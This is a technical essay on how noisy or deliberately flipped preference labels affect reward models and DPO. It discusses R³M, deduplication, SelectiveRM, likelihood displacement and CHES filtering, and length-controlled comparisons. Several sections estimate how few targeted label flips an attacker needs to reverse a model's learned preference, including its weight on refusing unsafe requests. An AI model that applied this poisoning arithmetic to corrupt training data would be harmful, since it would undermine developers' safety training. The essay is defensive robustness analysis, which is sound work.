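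Even when noise is random, the correction is reliable only in well-covered directions. At ε = 0.3, it converts an observed share q of favourable labels into (q − 0.3)/0.4. For formatting, this recovers the true share of 80% from an observed 62%. Refusal has only ten labels; if six are favourable, the corrected share is 75%, but if eight are, it is 125% and the loss has no minimum. If 30% of the labels flip at random, there is about a 46% chance that the refusal weight has no finite value.

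### Treating wrong labels as outliers

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces R³M, a method that works without an assumed noise rate. It adds a separate correction to each comparison's score gap t and penalises the sum of the corrections' sizes, so that most of them stay at zero. With the best corrections, the gradient of the loss with respect to t has its usual size, σ(−t), capped at the penalty strength λ.

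With λ = 0.2, if the model favors the correct response by a gap of 1.5, a wrong label pushes with strength 0.2 instead of 0.82, while a correct label still pushes with strength 0.18. One error among many correct labels therefore loses most of its influence.

The cap doesn't help once false labels form a majority in some direction. On the ten refusal comparisons, eight favourable labels give a weight of 2.94 with the cap and 1.39 without it, because the method treats the two unfavourable labels as errors. Flipping four of the favourable labels still reverses the sign, and the weight falls to −1.87 with the cap and −0.41 without it, because the method now discounts the four favourable labels that remain. DR-DPO, which also discounts surprising labels, did very badly against the targeted attack, probably for the same reason.

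Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the reward, weighted by how well the data covers each direction, is at most of order (s + d)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, n is the number of comparisons, and d is the number of unknown rewards (or of features, in a linear model). The bound holds even if the corruption is deliberate. But because the error is weighted by coverage, the bound allows a large error on a feature that only ten comparisons test. The proof also sets the penalty on corrections so high that any correction would add more to the penalty than it would improve the fit. R³M therefore sets every correction to zero and reduces to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, so the theorem doesn't show that R³M improves on that fit.

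The experiments give more direct evidence. On simulated robots, the team flipped the labels in each batch for the comparisons whose options differed most in true reward. The table shows the policy's return as a share of the return from training on the true reward.

| Robot | 6% flipped, ordinary loss | 6% flipped, R³M | 25% flipped, ordinary loss | 25% flipped, R³M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
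| Ant | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

R³M usually helped, but neither method learned much at 25%. These flips are chosen for their clarity and don't aim at a particular behaviour.

The language-model tests used a 7-billion-parameter model, with the original labels and with random flips. On the original labels, the R³M version of DPO beat the starting model in 64.1% of dialogue contests and 62.1% of summarisation contests, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for ordinary DPO. It also did better than DPO at every rate of random flips tested. These results support using R³M against random noise, but only the robot experiments tested chosen flips.

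### Near-duplicates and outvoting

Correct labels can outnumber false ones among near-duplicate comparisons, so deleting the duplicates can remove protection against them. Suppose ten comparisons have almost the same difference vector, and eight of their labels favour a feature. Reversing that preference takes four label flips. If a developer keeps only one of the ten at random, there is a 20% chance that its label is one of the two that disagree. Otherwise, flipping that one label reverses the preference.

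Merging the ten into one comparison with an averaged label keeps the 80% in favour, and reversing the preference still takes four flips among the ten. But a single flip outside the group can now reverse it too. Suppose an eleventh comparison tests the same feature and favours it, but falls just outside the similarity threshold. After merging, it counts as much as the other ten together, so flipping its label leaves a total of 0.8 in favour and 1.2 against. Without merging, the attacker would need four flips.

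Deduplication is more useful where repeats concentrate the data on one mixture of features. If hundreds of comparisons pair headings with a refusal, they precisely determine the combined weight of the two features but not the weight of each. Deleting some of them reduces their dominance, but only comparisons that vary one feature without the other can determine the separate weights.

SelectiveRM, a method from Pan and colleagues, uses similar examples to identify suspicious labels instead of deleting the repeats. It matches recorded ratings to model predictions, penalizing each match for both the distance between the two texts' embeddings and the disagreement between rating and prediction. It has to match only a set fraction of the data, so it leaves out the ratings that would incur the largest penalties. In a synthetic example, matching 60% of the data excluded every wrong rating. Pan and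 colleagues report that the method also outperformed earlier ones on several benchmarks.

SelectiveRM is designed for errors that are more common on some examples than on others. An attacker who flips most labels in a small group of similar examples could make the honest ratings look like outliers. The method also measures similarity between whole texts, so it would not treat the pasta and bicycle comparisons from the first section as near-duplicates.

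Training a language model on one comparison can also affect responses outside that comparison. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trained on a single comparison for one step and found that responses similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely, while the probability of an unrelated response hardly changed. Correct labels can therefore reinforce one another across different wordings, but the effect of a false label probably spreads in the same way.

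### Close pairs and likelihood displacement

In a linear model, flipping the label on a close pair has little effect because the difference vector is short. The features can also make two responses look more similar than they are. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, 35,256 of the 160,000 difference vectors were exactly zero, probably in part because the encoder read only 256 tokens of each prompt and response combined. Flipping these labels had no effect in that experiment, but it could affect a model that reads the full text.

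Close pairs cause a different problem in DPO, even when every label is correct. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

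A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −0.5) for "Yes", with starting probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state along the difference between their vectors, (0, −1), in which the first coordinate, their shared negative meaning, cancels. A move of four units leaves the raw score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 4 and raises "Yes" by 2. The probability of "No" falls to 53% and that of "Yes" rises to 46%, even though the model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly.

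For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES. Let a be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the preferred response and b the same sum for the rejected one. The score is a·b − a·a, which equals −a·x, where x = a − b is the difference vector. CHES therefore depends on both the length of x and its direction relative to a. Two identical responses score zero, and the highest scores go to pairs where b extends further than a in a's direction, often because the rejected response has more tokens.

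Models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback comparisons with different CHES scores. As predicted, the higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost. Edit distance, which measures how close the wording of two responses is, did not predict the losses.

Their main test trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own answers. In more than 70% of pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Keeping only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Keeping up to 15% had a similar effect, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

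This filter addresses a failure that correct labels cause, but it may make it easier for an attacker to reverse a preference by flipping selected labels. Pairs with two refusals provide little information about whether to refuse, so deleting them removes little protection. But if a quarter of the pairs contain one refusal and one compliant answer, keeping 5% of the data leaves at most a fifth of those pairs, and an attacker would need about a fifth as many flips to reverse the preference.

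The filter also doesn't suit every dataset. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, applied it to UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, ordinary DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 9.4%. The rate fell to 8.1% when the filter kept 90% of the data by CHES score, and to 6.2% when it kept 50%. In general chat, displacement may often be harmless because many other answers are good, and in that case the filter deletes useful comparisons. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that the risk is greater in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct.

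Pang and colleagues' own method trains on clear comparisons with DPO, then on ambiguous ones with supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the chosen response. It reached a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4%. But it treats comparisons as ambiguous when the two responses have similar quality ratings, and in UltraFeedback these pairs tended to have more distant embeddings. When the team instead selected pairs with close embeddings, the win rate was 8.8%, slightly below ordinary DPO.

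Adding a fine-tuning term to the DPO loss is a common remedy for displacement. In Razin and colleagues' test, the term prevented refusals from dropping but raised them less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), from November, used such a term and found that the implied reward of chosen responses stayed within 0.1 of zero, while the implied reward of rejected responses fell to −14.2. It did not test whether displacement would have occurred without the term. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the DPO objective itself to keep the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses from falling towards zero.

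The fine-tuning term is a remedy for displacement, but it doesn't necessarily protect against false labels, because it also increases how far each flipped label shifts the gradient. If the term has weight α and uses the whole response's log-probability, a flip shifts the gradient by (α + β) times the difference between the two log-probability gradients, instead of β times. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the shift is 11 times as large. The policy need not move 11 times as far, because the term also adds curvature.

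### Adding comparisons that separate quality from length

New comparisons can separate the effects of features that vary together in the original data. Suppose that in each of 100 comparisons, one response is one unit better and one unit longer than the other, and 90 of the labels favour it. The labels determine only the sum of the two weights, ln(90/10) = 2.20. Training that starts with both weights at zero splits this sum equally, so the model gives length a weight of 1.10 even if people care only about quality.

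The developer now adds 20 comparisons between equally good answers of different lengths. If annotators choose the longer answer half the time, the weight on length falls to zero and the weight on quality rises to 2.20. Random flips leave the added labels evenly split on average, so they don't systematically reverse this correction, though an estimate from only 20 labels is imprecise. An attacker can return the weight on length to 1.10 with five flips, which make 15 of the 20 labels favour the longer answer. With 200 added comparisons, the same attack would take 50 flips.

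*DCRM* scores existing pairs for this kind of separation. It divides the difference in reward between two responses by their total difference, measured by token edits and by the starting model's log-probabilities. The paper hypothesizes that training works better when the useful difference makes up a large share of the total. A pair whose responses differ only in one corrected error would score highly, but the responses would be so similar that the pair might cause displacement under DPO.

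If the annotators are biased towards long answers, they will also prefer the longer response in the added comparisons, and the new labels will reinforce the bias. A developer who has built each pair from equally good responses can avoid this by assigning the labels directly, half to the longer response and half to the shorter. A hostile annotator can then flip only the original labels. In this example, that leaves the weight on length at zero, and reversing the weight on quality takes 41 flips.
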